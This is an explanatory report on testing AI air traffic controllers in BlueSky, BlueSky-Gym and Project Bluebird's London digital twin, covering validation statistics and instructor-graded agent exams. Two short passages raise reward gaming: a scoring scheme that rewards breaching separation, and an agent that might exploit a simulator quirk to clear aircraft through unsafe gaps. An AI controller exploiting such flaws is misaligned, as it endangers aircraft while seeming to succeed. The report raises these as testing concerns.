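BlueSky simulates air traffic in real time or faster. Users control it with text commands, such as "HDG KL204 270", which turns flight KL204 to a heading of 270 degrees. A scenario file lists commands and when each takes effect.

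A learned controller can use the same BlueSky commands as a human user. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Quiet and Safe UAM Traffic Management* (2025) simulated air taxis over South Austin, Texas, using a scenario file that set each aircraft's route and take-off time. At every time step, the controller read the state of the traffic and sent altitude changes to BlueSky's command stack, the queue of instructions the simulator executes. The researchers trained the controller to balance noise on the ground against vertical separation.

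An aircraft performance model limits how fast each type of aircraft can fly, climb and accelerate. BlueSky includes an open model called OpenAP, and users with a licence can choose EUROCONTROL's BADA instead.

Users can also add wind. An aircraft's velocity over the ground is its velocity through the air plus the wind. If two aircraft fly in the same wind w, their relative velocity is

(v₁ + w) − (v₂ + w) = v₁ − v₂,

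so the wind cancels out. It can carry both aircraft off their routes, but as long as they hold their headings and airspeeds, it doesn't change how close they come to each other. Wind that varies from place to place is more dangerous. A crosswind of 30 metres per second moves an aircraft sideways by 4.9 nautical miles in five minutes. If a second aircraft is outside that wind, the distance between them can change by almost the whole separation minimum. A controller that passes a test with uniform wind has therefore passed an easy version.

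### BlueSky-Gym

BlueSky's developers did not design it for reinforcement learning, and researchers used to write their own software to connect the two. BlueSky-Gym provides this connection and seven standard tasks. In each task, the agent controls one aircraft and any others follow fixed rules.

| Task | What the agent controls | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Descent | Vertical speed | Hold an altitude as long as possible, then reach the runway |
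| Vertical conflicts | Vertical speed | The same, while avoiding cruising aircraft |
| Waypoints | Heading | Visit every waypoint once |
| Horizontal conflicts | Heading | Reach a waypoint and avoid other aircraft |
| Sector | Heading and speed | Leave a busy sector quickly and avoid other aircraft |
| Obstacles | Heading and speed | Reach a waypoint and avoid fixed obstacles |
| Merging | Heading and speed | Join a stream of aircraft approaching a runway |

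BlueSky-Gym generates a new random situation for every episode so that agents can't memorise a sequence of actions. That was a risk in earlier BlueSky studies. In *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (2019) and *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020), the aircraft started from the same positions in every run, and the South Austin controller trained on repeated runs of one scenario. As with randomised grid simulators, randomising the situations still doesn't prepare an agent for conditions the software never generates, such as wind.

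Groot and colleagues trained four standard algorithms on each task for two million time steps, with mostly default settings. All seven tasks could be learned, but no algorithm was best on all of them. PPO often trailed the others, perhaps because it needs more training. DDPG and TD3 didn't improve at all on the merging task, and the researchers don't know why. They call the experiment a proof of concept and compare the algorithms by reward, which mixes safety with other goals. Developers of AI controllers would also want to know how often aircraft lost separation.

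### Testing with position errors, wind and delays

*Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) describes a more direct test of safety in BlueSky. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* examines two geometric methods, neither of them learned. The first, Modified Voltage Potential (MVP), extends both aircraft's paths in a straight line and makes the smallest change that would keep them far enough apart. The second rules out every velocity that would lead to a conflict. The researchers add errors to the positions or velocities that the methods receive, and calculate

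IPR = (number of conflicts − number of losses of separation) / number of conflicts.

Each simulated pair of aircraft starts on a collision course and must pass at least 50 metres apart. If 30 of 1,000 conflicts end in a loss of separation, the share resolved successfully is 0.97.

At such short distances, small position errors matter. If two drones are due to pass 40 metres apart but a 15-metre error makes the distance look like 55 metres, the method misses the conflict. The same error is negligible against the en route minimum of 5 nautical miles (9,260 metres).

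Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty*, tested whether a learned agent needs to experience such errors in training. They trained one agent with exact positions and another with random errors in the observed positions, then compared both with MVP. The agent trained with exact positions was nearly as safe as the one trained with errors, and the learned approach consistently had fewer losses of separation than MVP.

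This is encouraging, because the first agent coped with errors it hadn't met in training. One possible reason is that random errors partly cancel over time. If each reading has an independent error, the error in the average of 25 readings is typically a fifth as large as the error in a single reading. Satellite positioning errors often persist for minutes, so a test with lasting errors would be harder. The comparison measures the benefit of training with errors, but testers have to run the same agent with and without errors to measure the harm they do.

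The learned agents mostly changed speed and kept their course. That may suit drones, which can slow down a lot, but airliners have a narrow range of speeds at cruising altitude. After five minutes, an airliner slowed by 20 knots is only 1.7 nautical miles behind where it would have been, about a third of the separation minimum.

Badea, Groot and colleagues, in *Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested en route traffic with wind and delays as well as position errors. They used their own simple environment, not BlueSky. A single policy controlled every aircraft, with a decision every five seconds:

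| Disturbance | Size |
|---|---|
| Position error | Up to 500 metres in any direction |
| Delay before an action takes effect | Up to 3 seconds |
| Wind | Up to 30 metres per second, the same everywhere |

The researchers trained the policy with position errors and delays at either half or all of the time steps. They report that it could keep aircraft safely apart under all three disturbances but had much room for improvement when it controlled heading, speed and altitude together.

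These disturbances are mild. The largest position error is about 5 per cent of the separation minimum, and the wind is uniform. The delay is shorter than the 5 seconds that EUROCONTROL's standard pilot takes to respond to an urgent collision warning, and pilots usually take longer to respond to a routine instruction.

The environment also lets aircraft change heading, speed and altitude instantly. A real aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute needs 30 seconds to gain 1,000 feet, and in that time two aircraft flying towards each other at 450 knots each get 7.5 nautical miles closer. Badea and colleagues allowed instant changes to find the best that learning could achieve, and they recommend repeating the experiment with realistic aircraft, for example in BlueSky.

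The scoring can also favor letting two aircraft come too close, a choice a human controller could never make. An aircraft loses 9 points for every step it spends on the second altitude level and 10 points for each breach of separation. If both aircraft lose points, a breach lasting one step (five seconds) means a loss of 20 points, while avoiding it by spending three steps on the other level means a loss of 27.

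Traffic density also affects these results, so a safety figure is of little use unless the density is given with it. Badea and colleagues trained their altitude policy with 10 aircraft and again with 20, which raises the number of pairs that could come into conflict from 45 to 190. Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024) use BlueSky in *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning* to study how density during training affects learned conflict resolution for drones.

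### The dispute over simplified air traffic control

Carvell and colleagues work on Project Bluebird, the British project behind the London digital twin. They argue that academic research has been solving the wrong problem. After more than fifty years of research, the closest system they know of to automated decision-making is ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype that uses hand-written rules and isn't yet in operation. They blame much of this on researchers for simplifying the task to suit their chosen technique. An agent that does well on the simplified task can't work alongside human controllers, because it is doing a different job from theirs.

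In BlueSky-Gym's sector task, for example, the agent steers one aircraft out of the sector as fast as possible and can't change its altitude. It never has to direct the other aircraft, meet conditions agreed with other controllers, or leave the traffic in a state that stays safe without further instructions, so it could score highly without being able to do any of these things.

This criticism convincingly shows the limits of what such scores prove, but it explains the lack of automation less well. ARGOS comes from an organisation that knows air traffic control well, and it isn't in operation either. Proving a system safe and getting it approved probably delay automation even when the developers understand the task.

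Open, simple environments also have advantages that a realistic test may lack. Anyone can download BlueSky-Gym, repeat an experiment and try a new algorithm under the same conditions. Project Bluebird tests its agents on exercises from the NATS training college, and instructors judge the results. The exercises are proprietary, so Carvell and colleagues can't publish them, but they intend to release an equivalent open set. Their test is also simplified, since it is based on the college's basic course and leaves out radio communication.

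Simple simulators can be useful for the first stage of training. Moec, Groot and Ellerbroek (2025), in *Mixed-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Conflict-Resolution*, trained five algorithms for 3 million time steps each, first in a simple simulator and then in a more detailed one. They compared this with training in the detailed simulator alone.

| Algorithm | Share of training in the simple simulator | Change in final reward | Change in training time |
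|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 60% | +24% | −20% |
| DDPG | 40% | +37% | −16% |

PPO and A2C, which learn only from their most recent experience, gained almost nothing or got worse. SAC and DDPG also reuse older experience, which may help them adjust to the second simulator.

The percentages are hard to translate into safety because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. Raising a score from −10 to −7.6 is a 24 per cent improvement, but if every episode earned an extra 100 points, the same change would be from 90 to 92.4, or less than 3 per cent. The results show that some of what an agent learns in a simple simulator carries over to a better one, but they don't justify skipping the better one, since the researchers measured the final reward there.

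Researchers can use an open benchmark to show that one algorithm learns a task faster than another, and others can verify the result. They need a test that includes the whole of a controller's job to find out whether the resulting agent could do it.

### What the three sectors share

Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues compared decisions in power grids, railways and air traffic in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). They found that operators in the three sectors face similar kinds of decisions and judge AI assistants by similar criteria, such as whether they can trust the assistant and whether its suggestions are relevant. Railways and air traffic were the most alike. The consequences of a decision were mostly specific to each sector.

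The similarity between railways and air traffic makes sense, because both involve keeping vehicles apart on planned routes, and one delay can disrupt many others. Electricity has no planned route. In one important way, however, trains resemble neither aircraft nor power flows:

| | Power grid | Railway | Air traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical decision | Switch lines or busbars | Reroute or hold a train | Change heading, speed or level |
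| How trouble spreads | Power moves to other lines | Delays pass to other trains | Avoiding one aircraft creates a conflict with another |
| If the controller stops acting | The grid keeps running until something overloads | Trains can stop and wait | Aircraft keep flying on their last instructions |

A railway controller that becomes unsure can stop the trains, though this causes delays. An air traffic controller cannot stop aircraft in flight, and a grid controller can safely do nothing only while the grid is secure. Tests of what happens when the AI fails therefore have to differ by sector, even if all three sectors use the same robustness indicator.

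Measures of workload, trust and usability are easier to share across sectors, as are the interface and the way agents connect to simulators. CORDIS describes the framework as working in all three sectors, but this means that the software and methods fit each one. There are no comparable performance figures yet. The platform Bessa presented contains Grid2Op, agents for power grids and a power flow solver. He lists the railway work as outside the platform, for possible collaboration later.

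## Project Bluebird: measuring how well a digital twin matches UK airspace

Unlike BlueSky-Gym's tasks, the London digital twin is meant to represent the traffic of a real sector, and its developers have published measurements of how closely it does. They work on Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI) and the University of Exeter. The team has more than 40 experts, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird* page.

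### What the twin contains

The twin models the airspace of London Area Control from flight level 195 to flight level 660, or roughly 19,500 to 66,000 feet. A flight level is an altitude in hundreds of feet, measured against a standard air pressure. The twin includes only a simplified version of the lower airspace, where London Terminal Control handles arrivals and departures for the main London airports.

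Pepper and colleagues built the twin on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including radar positions, flight plans, the clearances that air traffic controllers issued and the coordinations between sectors. Agents receive forecasts from the UK Met Office. For historical traffic, the wind that moves the aircraft comes from a later reconstruction of the weather, which combines observations with a weather model.

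A user chooses one or more sectors to simulate, and the twin replays recorded flights everywhere else. When a flight comes under a simulated sector's control, the trajectory predictor computes its movements until it leaves the airspace. Agents can issue eleven types of clearance. Because the other flights are replayed, they can't react to an agent's decisions. If an agent hands over a flight two minutes late, the traffic in neighbouring sectors still flies exactly as recorded.

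The twin advances in six-second steps, the usual interval between radar updates. It runs at about 10 times real time when simulating all of London Area Control, and at up to 200 times real time in the simplest scenarios.

### From one descent to many

The industry-standard trajectory predictor is BADA, EUROCONTROL's aircraft performance model. It treats a climb or descent as a balance of energy. Leaving out a correction for air temperature, its main equation is

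rate of climb = f × (T − D) × V / (m × g),

where T is the engines' thrust, D is the drag, V is the speed through the air, m is the aircraft's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The factor f determines how much of the energy goes into changing height and how much into changing speed. In a descent, drag exceeds thrust and the rate is negative.

In an invented example, a Boeing 737-800 with a mass of 65,000 kilograms flies at 220 metres per second. Its drag exceeds its thrust by 30,000 newtons and f is 1, so it descends at 10.35 metres per second, or about 2,040 feet per minute. If the difference were 27,000 newtons, it would descend at about 1,830 feet per minute, and a descent of 22,700 feet would take about 75 seconds longer.

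BADA uses standard values for each aircraft type, so it gives every 737-800 the same descent from a given level. Real descents vary with mass, performance settings and the pilot's timing, all unknown to the air traffic controller. *Probabilistic Simulation of Aircraft Descent via a Hybrid Physics-Data Approach* (Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas, 2025) reports that adjusting the mass helps with climbs but not enough with descents. The paper's recorded 737-800 descents varied more widely than the descents BADA produced across the whole range of possible masses. The paper attributes the difficulty with descents mainly to airline and airspace procedures.

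Their solution keeps BADA's equation and replaces its standard drag and airspeed with values learned from recorded flights:

1. They collected 116,066 descents by 13 aircraft types over England and Wales from July to September 2019.
2. Aircraft transmit their airspeed but not their drag. The researchers therefore rearranged the equation to find the drag that would explain each recorded descent.
3. They described every drag and airspeed profile as an average curve plus a weighted sum of a few standard curves.
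4. For each aircraft type, they fitted a probability distribution to the weights. The predictor draws a set of weights from it for each new aircraft.

Written out, the drag and airspeed at height h are

D(h) = μ_D(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

V(h) = μ_V(h) + β₁ψ₁(h) + β₂ψ₂(h) + …

The μ terms are the average curves, φ and ψ are the standard curves, and α and β are the random weights. A 737-800 has 13 weights for drag and 2 for airspeed. The airspeed is calibrated airspeed, which is close to what the pilot's instrument shows. The predictor converts it to speed through the air.

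The "drag" in this model includes more than air resistance. The researchers assumed the standard mass and thrust for every flight, so a heavy aircraft or one with its speed brakes out appears in the data as an aircraft with unusual drag. This accounts for unknown quantities without estimating each one, but an agent can't learn from the model why a particular aircraft is descending slowly.

The twin models climbs the same way, but corrects thrust instead of drag. For level flight, it draws a cruising speed from recorded speeds. If users set all the weights to zero, the predictor returns a single most likely trajectory, which agents and human controllers can use for planning.

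The predictor keeps the equation, so it can't produce a descent that breaks the equation's energy balance. It also rejects any sample whose drag or airspeed goes more than 5 per cent beyond the range in the training data at that height. It rejects about 4 to 5 per cent of samples for the most common jets, but 15 per cent for the Dash 8, a turboprop. Real Dash 8s often descend at one steady rate and then switch to a steeper one, and the predictor smooths this into a curve. It also fails to reproduce some 737-800 descents that start slowly and then continue at a normal rate.

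A more serious concern for agents is that Hodgkin and colleagues trained their predictor only on descents without speed instructions or a required level at a waypoint, yet agents in the twin can give both kinds of instruction. Their tests therefore give no direct evidence of how well the predictor handles an aircraft following either kind.

### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that breaks a general claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each. Keane and colleagues are building one for the twin. Its top claim is that the twin has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". They limit the intended use to predicting the effects of clearances in London's sectors and in the NATS basic course exercises, to train and test agents. A tool for live operations would need a separate safety argument.

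Below the top claim are four arguments, each with its own standard of comparison.

| Argument | What it examines | What it compares this with |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Processed flight and weather data | The real world |
| Virtual environment | Replayed flights | The processed data |
| Trajectory predictor | Predicted flights | Replayed flights |
| Agents | Agents' performance in the twin | Standards for human air traffic controllers |

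Each argument relies on the one before it. A predictor that matches the replay perfectly is still wrong if the replay contains bad data.

### Errors in the data

Keane and colleagues want evidence that the data are complete, recent enough and limited to the airspace and traffic the twin is meant to represent. The wrong correction could easily make some of the errors they describe worse. For example, if two flights carry the same callsign by mistake, their combined track appears to jump across the map at an impossible speed. A filter that deletes impossible speeds would discard two good flights, when the right correction is to separate them.

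Clearance records can also be wrong, because NATS's system sometimes records "descend when ready" as "descend now" by default. A simulated aircraft would then descend immediately, while the real one waited. Checking the radio recordings of millions of flights isn't feasible, so the team uses radar data to measure how long each aircraft waited and relabels the clearance accordingly. This is sensible, but a slow pilot who was told "descend now" may look the same as a prompt one who was told "descend when ready", so the relabelling could remove some of the pilot delay that the twin should reproduce.

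### How replay isolates an error

In replay mode, the twin moves each aircraft along its recorded positions and predicts nothing. Developers can use this to divide the total error into parts:

predicted − real = (predicted − replayed) + (replayed − processed) + (processed − real)

Suppose a prediction puts an aircraft 2 nautical miles ahead of its position in the processed radar data. If the replay is already 0.3 nautical miles ahead of that data, only 1.7 nautical miles of the error come from the prediction, and improving the predictor can't remove the other 0.3.

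Part of the replay error comes from the six-second steps, during which an aircraft at 450 knots covers 0.75 nautical miles. Keane and colleagues measure this part of the error by drawing straight lines between the replayed positions and comparing them with the original radar points.

Replay doesn't separate everything, because some wrong inputs have no effect until the predictor uses them. If the twin has the wrong route for a flight, the replay still follows the recorded positions, and the mistake looks like a prediction error. The team therefore checks the predictor's inputs individually:

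- **Starting position.** Does each aircraft appear where the data put it?
- **Wind.** The twin takes an aircraft's speed over the ground from radar, removes the effect of the wind and converts the result to calibrated airspeed. It should then match the airspeed that the aircraft transmitted. A mismatch points to the wind data or the conversion.
- **Flight details.** Do the route and other attributes match the records?
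- **Clearances.** Has the twin interpreted each instruction correctly?

The last check exposes some known gaps. The twin can't yet simulate holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, or conditional clearances, such as a speed that applies from 12 miles before a waypoint. It also treats "at least this speed" as "exactly this speed". If a controller asks for 250 knots or more and the pilot flies 280, in five minutes the simulated aircraft will fall behind the real one by at least 2.5 nautical miles, half the horizontal separation minimum. Replay lets developers trace that error to the twin's set of clearances, so they don't adjust the drag model unnecessarily.

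Replay also can't test clearances that nobody gave. If an agent turns an aircraft that the human controller left alone, confidence in the result depends on the predictor.

### Scenarios written by language models

Recorded traffic contains few unusual situations, so the twin can also generate scenarios. A large language model creates them from a simplified map of a sector, with points 20 nautical miles apart, and a request for a certain number of aircraft, routes and conflicts. Keane and colleagues make a separate claim about each language model, because success with one doesn't show that another will follow the same request.

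Their worked example is OpenAI's GPT-5. They varied one parameter at a time, such as the number of aircraft (from 2 to 30), and averaged the results over ten artificial sectors. They verified that every request had a solution, so that impossible requests wouldn't lower the model's score. They required a perfect score on scenarios without conflicts. GPT-5 achieved this when an automatic check flagged its mistakes and let it try again, and came close without this help.

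These results show that the model follows instructions, but not that its traffic is realistic. A scenario can contain exactly eight aircraft and no conflicts, as requested, and still look unlike real traffic over London. Keane and colleagues plan to compare generated scenarios with real traffic from held-out days or sectors. They also want air traffic controllers to rate the results of requests that software can't easily verify, such as two aircraft in trail with a third crossing their path.

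### Errors in position

The assurance case divides the error in a predicted position into along-track error (in the aircraft's direction of travel), cross-track error (to the side) and vertical error. Suppose an aircraft is flying north, and the prediction puts it 1.5 nautical miles too far north, 0.4 nautical miles too far west and 600 feet too high. The along-track error suggests that the predicted ground speed was wrong, and the cross-track error suggests that the predicted route was wrong. The vertical error may come from a wrong rate of climb or from a change of level at the wrong time.

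A single straight-line distance would hide the worst of these, the 600-foot vertical difference. The total would be about 1.56 nautical miles, and the 600 feet would add less than 0.01 nautical miles to it, although 600 feet is 60 per cent of the vertical separation minimum.

Errors also grow with time, so an error figure is hard to interpret without its look-ahead interval, the time between the start of a prediction and its comparison with the record. After each interval, the test returns the simulated aircraft to its replayed position and starts again. Keane and colleagues chose two intervals. The first is one six-second radar update, during which at most one clearance takes effect. The second runs from one clearance to the next, which is closer to how long an agent has to rely on a prediction.

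The measured error depends heavily on the interval chosen. If the predicted ground speed is 10 knots too high, the along-track error is 0.017 nautical miles after six seconds and 0.83 nautical miles after five minutes. A drawback of measuring between clearances is that the interval varies. Aircraft that receive frequent instructions have less time to drift from the prediction, so a predictor could appear more accurate in a busy sector than in a quiet one.

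Pepper and colleagues ran the most-likely mode and BADA on the same week of real flights, starting on 1 July 2019. The table gives the mean absolute errors they report in speed and rate of descent for descending 737-800s.

| | Twin | BADA | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated airspeed | 16.8 knots | 23.0 knots | 27% |
| Rate of descent | 566 feet per minute | 1,009 feet per minute | 44% |

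That week lies within the three months of training data. The predictor is unlikely to have memorised individual flights, since its average curves come from about 33,000 descents. The bigger problem is that the test, like the training data, covers only summer 2019, so it can't show how accurate the predictor is for procedures that airlines have adopted since then.

Keane and colleagues require these predictions to be at least better than BADA's, which is a reasonable first test but a low one. An error of 566 feet per minute that lasted two minutes would make the predicted height wrong by more than 1,100 feet. An agent that planned with only the most likely trajectory would need a wide margin around it.

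### Matching the spread of real descents

A predictor that samples trajectories should also produce the right variety of them. Keane and colleagues measure this with two distances between distributions, which they apply to the time an aircraft takes to reach the bottom of its descent.

The **Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance** is the largest difference, at any moment, between the share of recorded descents that have finished and the share of generated descents that have finished. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1.

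The **Wasserstein distance** is the average absolute difference between the two sets of descent times when the shortest is paired with the shortest, the second shortest with the second shortest, and so on. It has the same unit as the quantity being compared, here seconds.

Suppose three recorded descents take 10, 12 and 14 minutes. If the simulator generates descents of 11, 13 and 15 minutes, the KS distance is one third and the Wasserstein distance is one minute. If it generates 12-minute descents every time, the average is right and the KS distance is still one third, but the Wasserstein distance rises to 80 seconds because the simulated descents don't vary.

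The published example compares generated 737-800 descents with recorded ones held back from training. The transition is the height at which pilots switch from holding a Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) to holding a calibrated airspeed.

| Quantity | KS distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated airspeed above the transition | 0.159 | 2.73 knots |
| Calibrated airspeed below the transition | 0.149 | 4.49 knots |
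| Rate of descent above the transition | 0.145 | 180 feet per minute |
| Rate of descent below the transition | 0.149 | 187 feet per minute |
| Time to bottom of descent | 0.158 | 31.8 seconds |

The KS distance for descent time means that, at some moment, the share of flights that have finished descending differs by almost 16 percentage points between the recorded and generated data. That gap is too large to be sampling noise. With 10,000 generated descents and 2,000 recorded ones, for example, chance alone would produce a KS distance above about 0.03 only one time in twenty.

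It is harder to decide whether 0.158 is good enough. Keane and colleagues set no pass mark, because BADA gives only one trajectory and so can't serve as a benchmark for variety. For now they judge the result by whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions of their own model do better. The word "sufficient" in the top claim therefore has no definition for this quantity.

Hodgkin and colleagues had already found closer matches. They compared a single Gaussian distribution for the weights with a mixture of Gaussians and with a normalising flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one.

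| 737-800, time to bottom of descent | Gaussian | Mixture | Normalising flow | BADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS distance | 0.158 | 0.086 | 0.077 | – |
| Wasserstein distance | 31.8 s | 24.3 s | 26.8 s | – |
| Error in the average | 28.3 s | 24.3 s | 26.8 s | 168 s |

Keane and colleagues report that the twin uses the single Gaussian. Pepper and colleagues describe its model as a mixture, but the distances they give are those of the single Gaussian. The simpler model makes sense for rare aircraft. For the BE20, a small turboprop with only 257 recorded descents, the Gaussian's Wasserstein distance is 22 seconds, compared with 62 for the flow. For the 737-800, with more than 41,000 descents, the twin could use one of the better models.

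In the last row of the table, the difference between the two average descent times accounts for 28.3 seconds of the Gaussian's 31.8-second Wasserstein distance, which can't be smaller than that difference. The generated descents therefore have roughly the right variety, but their average duration is off by about 28 seconds, or about 940 feet at 2,000 feet per minute. This error builds up over a whole descent, so it matters less to an agent that updates its plan every few minutes.

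BADA's average was wrong by 168 seconds, so the learned model cuts that error by more than 80 per cent. This reduction is much larger than the 44 per cent for rate-of-descent error, but the two figures measure different things, and matching the average of thousands of flights is easier than predicting one of them. The match between distributions matters more for training agents on varied traffic, while an agent planning for a particular flight depends on the error for individual aircraft.

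### Whether the stated uncertainty is right

An agent can also use a group of sampled trajectories to judge how sure to be about one flight. Keane and colleagues propose testing these uncertainty estimates with a calibration curve. A range predicted to contain the real value 95 per cent of the time should do so for about 95 of every 100 flights. But a very wide range would contain almost every descent and be useless for planning, so they combine calibration with the continuous ranked probability score, which gets worse both when the samples miss the real value and when they are needlessly spread out.

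A later paper, *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026), uses these ranges in a filter that identifies which aircraft matter to each other from an air traffic controller's point of view. For two aircraft at different heights whose paths will cross, the filter uses the twin to draw a cone of possible heights around each one, based on the last instruction that aircraft received. The cone extends two standard deviations, which for a Gaussian distribution covers about 95 per cent of outcomes. If the predicted ranges were too narrow, the cones would be too, and the filter could leave out a pair that a controller would want to watch.

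### The comparison with the college simulator

The twin has a separate predictor for the NATS basic course. It copies the software in the training college's simulator, which moves aircraft without random variation. Instructors designed the conflicts in the exercises by hand, and a small difference in speed or climb could remove a conflict or create a new one, so an agent would be taking a different test from the human trainees.

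Carvell and colleagues checked the three exercises in which instructors grade the agents. They took the logs of 46 simulations that trainees completed between November 2024 and June 2025, gave the twin the same starting conditions and clearances, and compared the resulting trajectories.

| Exercise | Simulations | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error | Aircraft within the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
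| 1 | 18 | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet | 97.9% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet | 92.1% |

An aircraft passed if its error never exceeded 2.5 nautical miles horizontally or 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically. College instructors suggested these thresholds, which are half the separation minima, because differences this small are unlikely to change the conflicts in an exercise. The researchers examined each aircraft that exceeded them and confirmed that the error had no significant effect, such as adding or removing a conflict.

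The third exercise has the smallest mean horizontal error but the most aircraft outside the thresholds, so it is useful to report both figures. Pepper and colleagues made a similar comparison for the course's 31 practice exercises, with 32 trainee runs of each. The average errors were well below the thresholds in every exercise, but averaging over a whole exercise could hide a few aircraft with large errors.

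The thresholds also apply to each aircraft separately, while a conflict involves two. Suppose two aircraft pass 7 nautical miles apart in the college simulator, and the twin places each of them 2 miles closer to the other. Both errors are within the threshold, but the aircraft now pass 3 miles apart and lose separation. This should be rare, because typical errors are a quarter of a mile. Directly comparing the conflicts in the two simulators would show how often it happens.

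The researchers left out aircraft that never entered the training sector or that received clearances the twin and the agents don't use. For the remaining aircraft, there is strong evidence that agents face the same exercises as trainees. This evidence doesn't extend to real aircraft, because the comparison is between two simulations.

### Connecting and scoring agents

The last of the four arguments is about how the agents use the twin. Messages between the agents and the twin must arrive complete and with the correct timestamp, ideally within one six-second radar update. A delayed message could make an agent turn an aircraft too late, and the instructors would blame the agent.

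The twin then scores each run. It checks for losses of separation and whether aircraft would have stayed separated without further instructions, using wide margins for uncertainty. It also records whether they left the sector early or missed their agreed exit level. The twin estimates fuel use from BADA because it has no measurements, so Keane and colleagues suggest that transit time could be a simpler substitute.

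They expect agents to maintain separation at all times and, on the other measures, to match experienced air traffic controllers according to a statistical test. But a trial with too few runs may find no significant difference between an excellent controller and a mediocre agent. It would be safer to state in advance how much worse an agent may be, and to require evidence that the gap is smaller than that.

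Agents must also be able to explain their plans. The twin can draw an agent's intended route on the radar display and circle the aircraft that influenced a decision. An explanation could also be counterfactual, for example that the agent would not have turned one aircraft if another had been 1,000 feet higher.

### Uses ahead of full assurance

Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin is assured for its intended use. They describe their assurance case as a map of the evidence still to be produced, and planned a workshop with regulators and other experts in March 2026 to improve it. Pepper and colleagues also note that the predictor models the typical behaviour of an aircraft type but doesn't yet learn from an individual aircraft's radar track, and that users have to set up emergencies such as radio failures by hand.

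NATS (2026) announced that it had used BLADE, a recruitment and training platform that grew out of Project Bluebird, in its assessments of trainee air traffic controllers in autumn 2025. Assessing trainees probably doesn't require as accurate a simulation as testing agents does, because an unrealistic climb rate affects all candidates alike and none of them practises for thousands of simulated hours.

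Reinforcement learning agents do, which raises the question of whether developers can assure the twin separately from the agents. Keane and colleagues assume for now that they can, but leave the question open and acknowledge that the two together may behave in ways that tests of each alone wouldn't reveal. An agent might discover that simulated 737-800s never start descending slowly, and learn to clear them through gaps that a real one would miss. The distances between distributions wouldn't change, because they come from past flights under human control. To find such a problem, developers would have to collect the situations that a trained agent creates most often and check the predictor again in those.

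## Project Bluebird: AI agents assessed by instructors, and the move to live data

Project Bluebird takes its standard for good air traffic control from the NATS training college, since a realistic simulator doesn't provide one. In Machine Basic Training (MBT), AI agents take the same simulator exams as trainee controllers while instructors watch, and a certified assessor decides whether each agent has passed.

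Carvell and colleagues report results for two agents, Hawk, which follows rules, and Falcon, which computes its plans by optimisation. Neither is a learned policy. Assessors found no loss of separation in the exercises they commented on, but both agents failed on safety.

### From trainee course to agent exam

UK regulations determine what the five-month basic course must teach. Trainees demonstrate 39 of the course's objectives in practical exercises and the rest in written or oral exams. Over a year, Carvell and colleagues held 15 workshops with working controllers and instructors to decide how the practical part could apply to software. The workshops produced a list of 64 behaviours, which are more specific than the objectives. Agents have to show 39 of these behaviours in full and 3 in part, and the other 22 are out of scope.

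The college grades trainees on six competencies. MBT keeps safety, controlling, planning and part of coordination, and leaves out communication and human factors.

| Task | Human trainee | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Giving instructions | Speaks by radio to a person playing the pilots | Sends text commands, several at once if it likes |
| Keeping records | Updates paper flight strips | The software updates them |
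| Agreeing exit conditions | Negotiates with neighbouring sectors | Receives fixed conditions and has to meet them |
| Allowing for wind | Required | Developers can switch the wind off |
| Attitude and resilience | Assessed | Not assessed |

Some of these omissions hardly affect the traffic, but leaving out the radio does. If an instruction and the pilot's reply take ten seconds, a human who wants to turn four aircraft can't start on the last one for half a minute. In that time, an aircraft at 450 knots covers 3.75 nautical miles. In the exam, an agent can turn all four at once, so a plan that works there might come too late over a real radio channel.

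The agents can use about 30 practice exercises without limit. The exam is three other 30-minute exercises, which the team holds back, as the college does with its trainees. An instructor watches each run and writes a report that grades every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. The assessor then considers all the reports together and judges each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and an isolated small error rarely leads to failure, though a repeated one may.

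### How far the instructors agree

To check whether grades depended on who gave them, Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors grade each one independently. Agreement between instructors, measured two ways, was 0.59 (mean Spearman's rho) and 0.64 (Kendall's W).

Spearman's rho compares how two instructors rank the same performances. It is 1 if they put them in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. Kendall's W measures agreement within a whole group, from 0 to 1. The two figures are nearly the same piece of evidence. When m instructors rank the same items without ties,

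mean rho = (mW − 1) / (m − 1),

and with m = 7 and W = 0.64 this gives 0.58. Seven instructors who graded at random would still have a W of about 1/7, or 0.14, on average. To rule out chance, the researchers shuffled the scores many times and recalculated both measures, and the real values were clearly higher than the shuffled ones.

The test supports the claim that instructors distinguish better controlling from worse in much the same way. They also graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees, even though agents make unfamiliar mistakes that could have made the grading less consistent.

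It gives less support to any single grade, because a rho of 0.59 describes the agreement between two individual instructors. By a standard formula for combining raters, the average of seven instructors' grades would have a reliability of 7 × 0.59 / (1 + 6 × 0.59) = 0.91, but in the exam only one instructor watches each run. The assessor's review of the written evidence probably helps, though the researchers didn't test how consistent assessors are.

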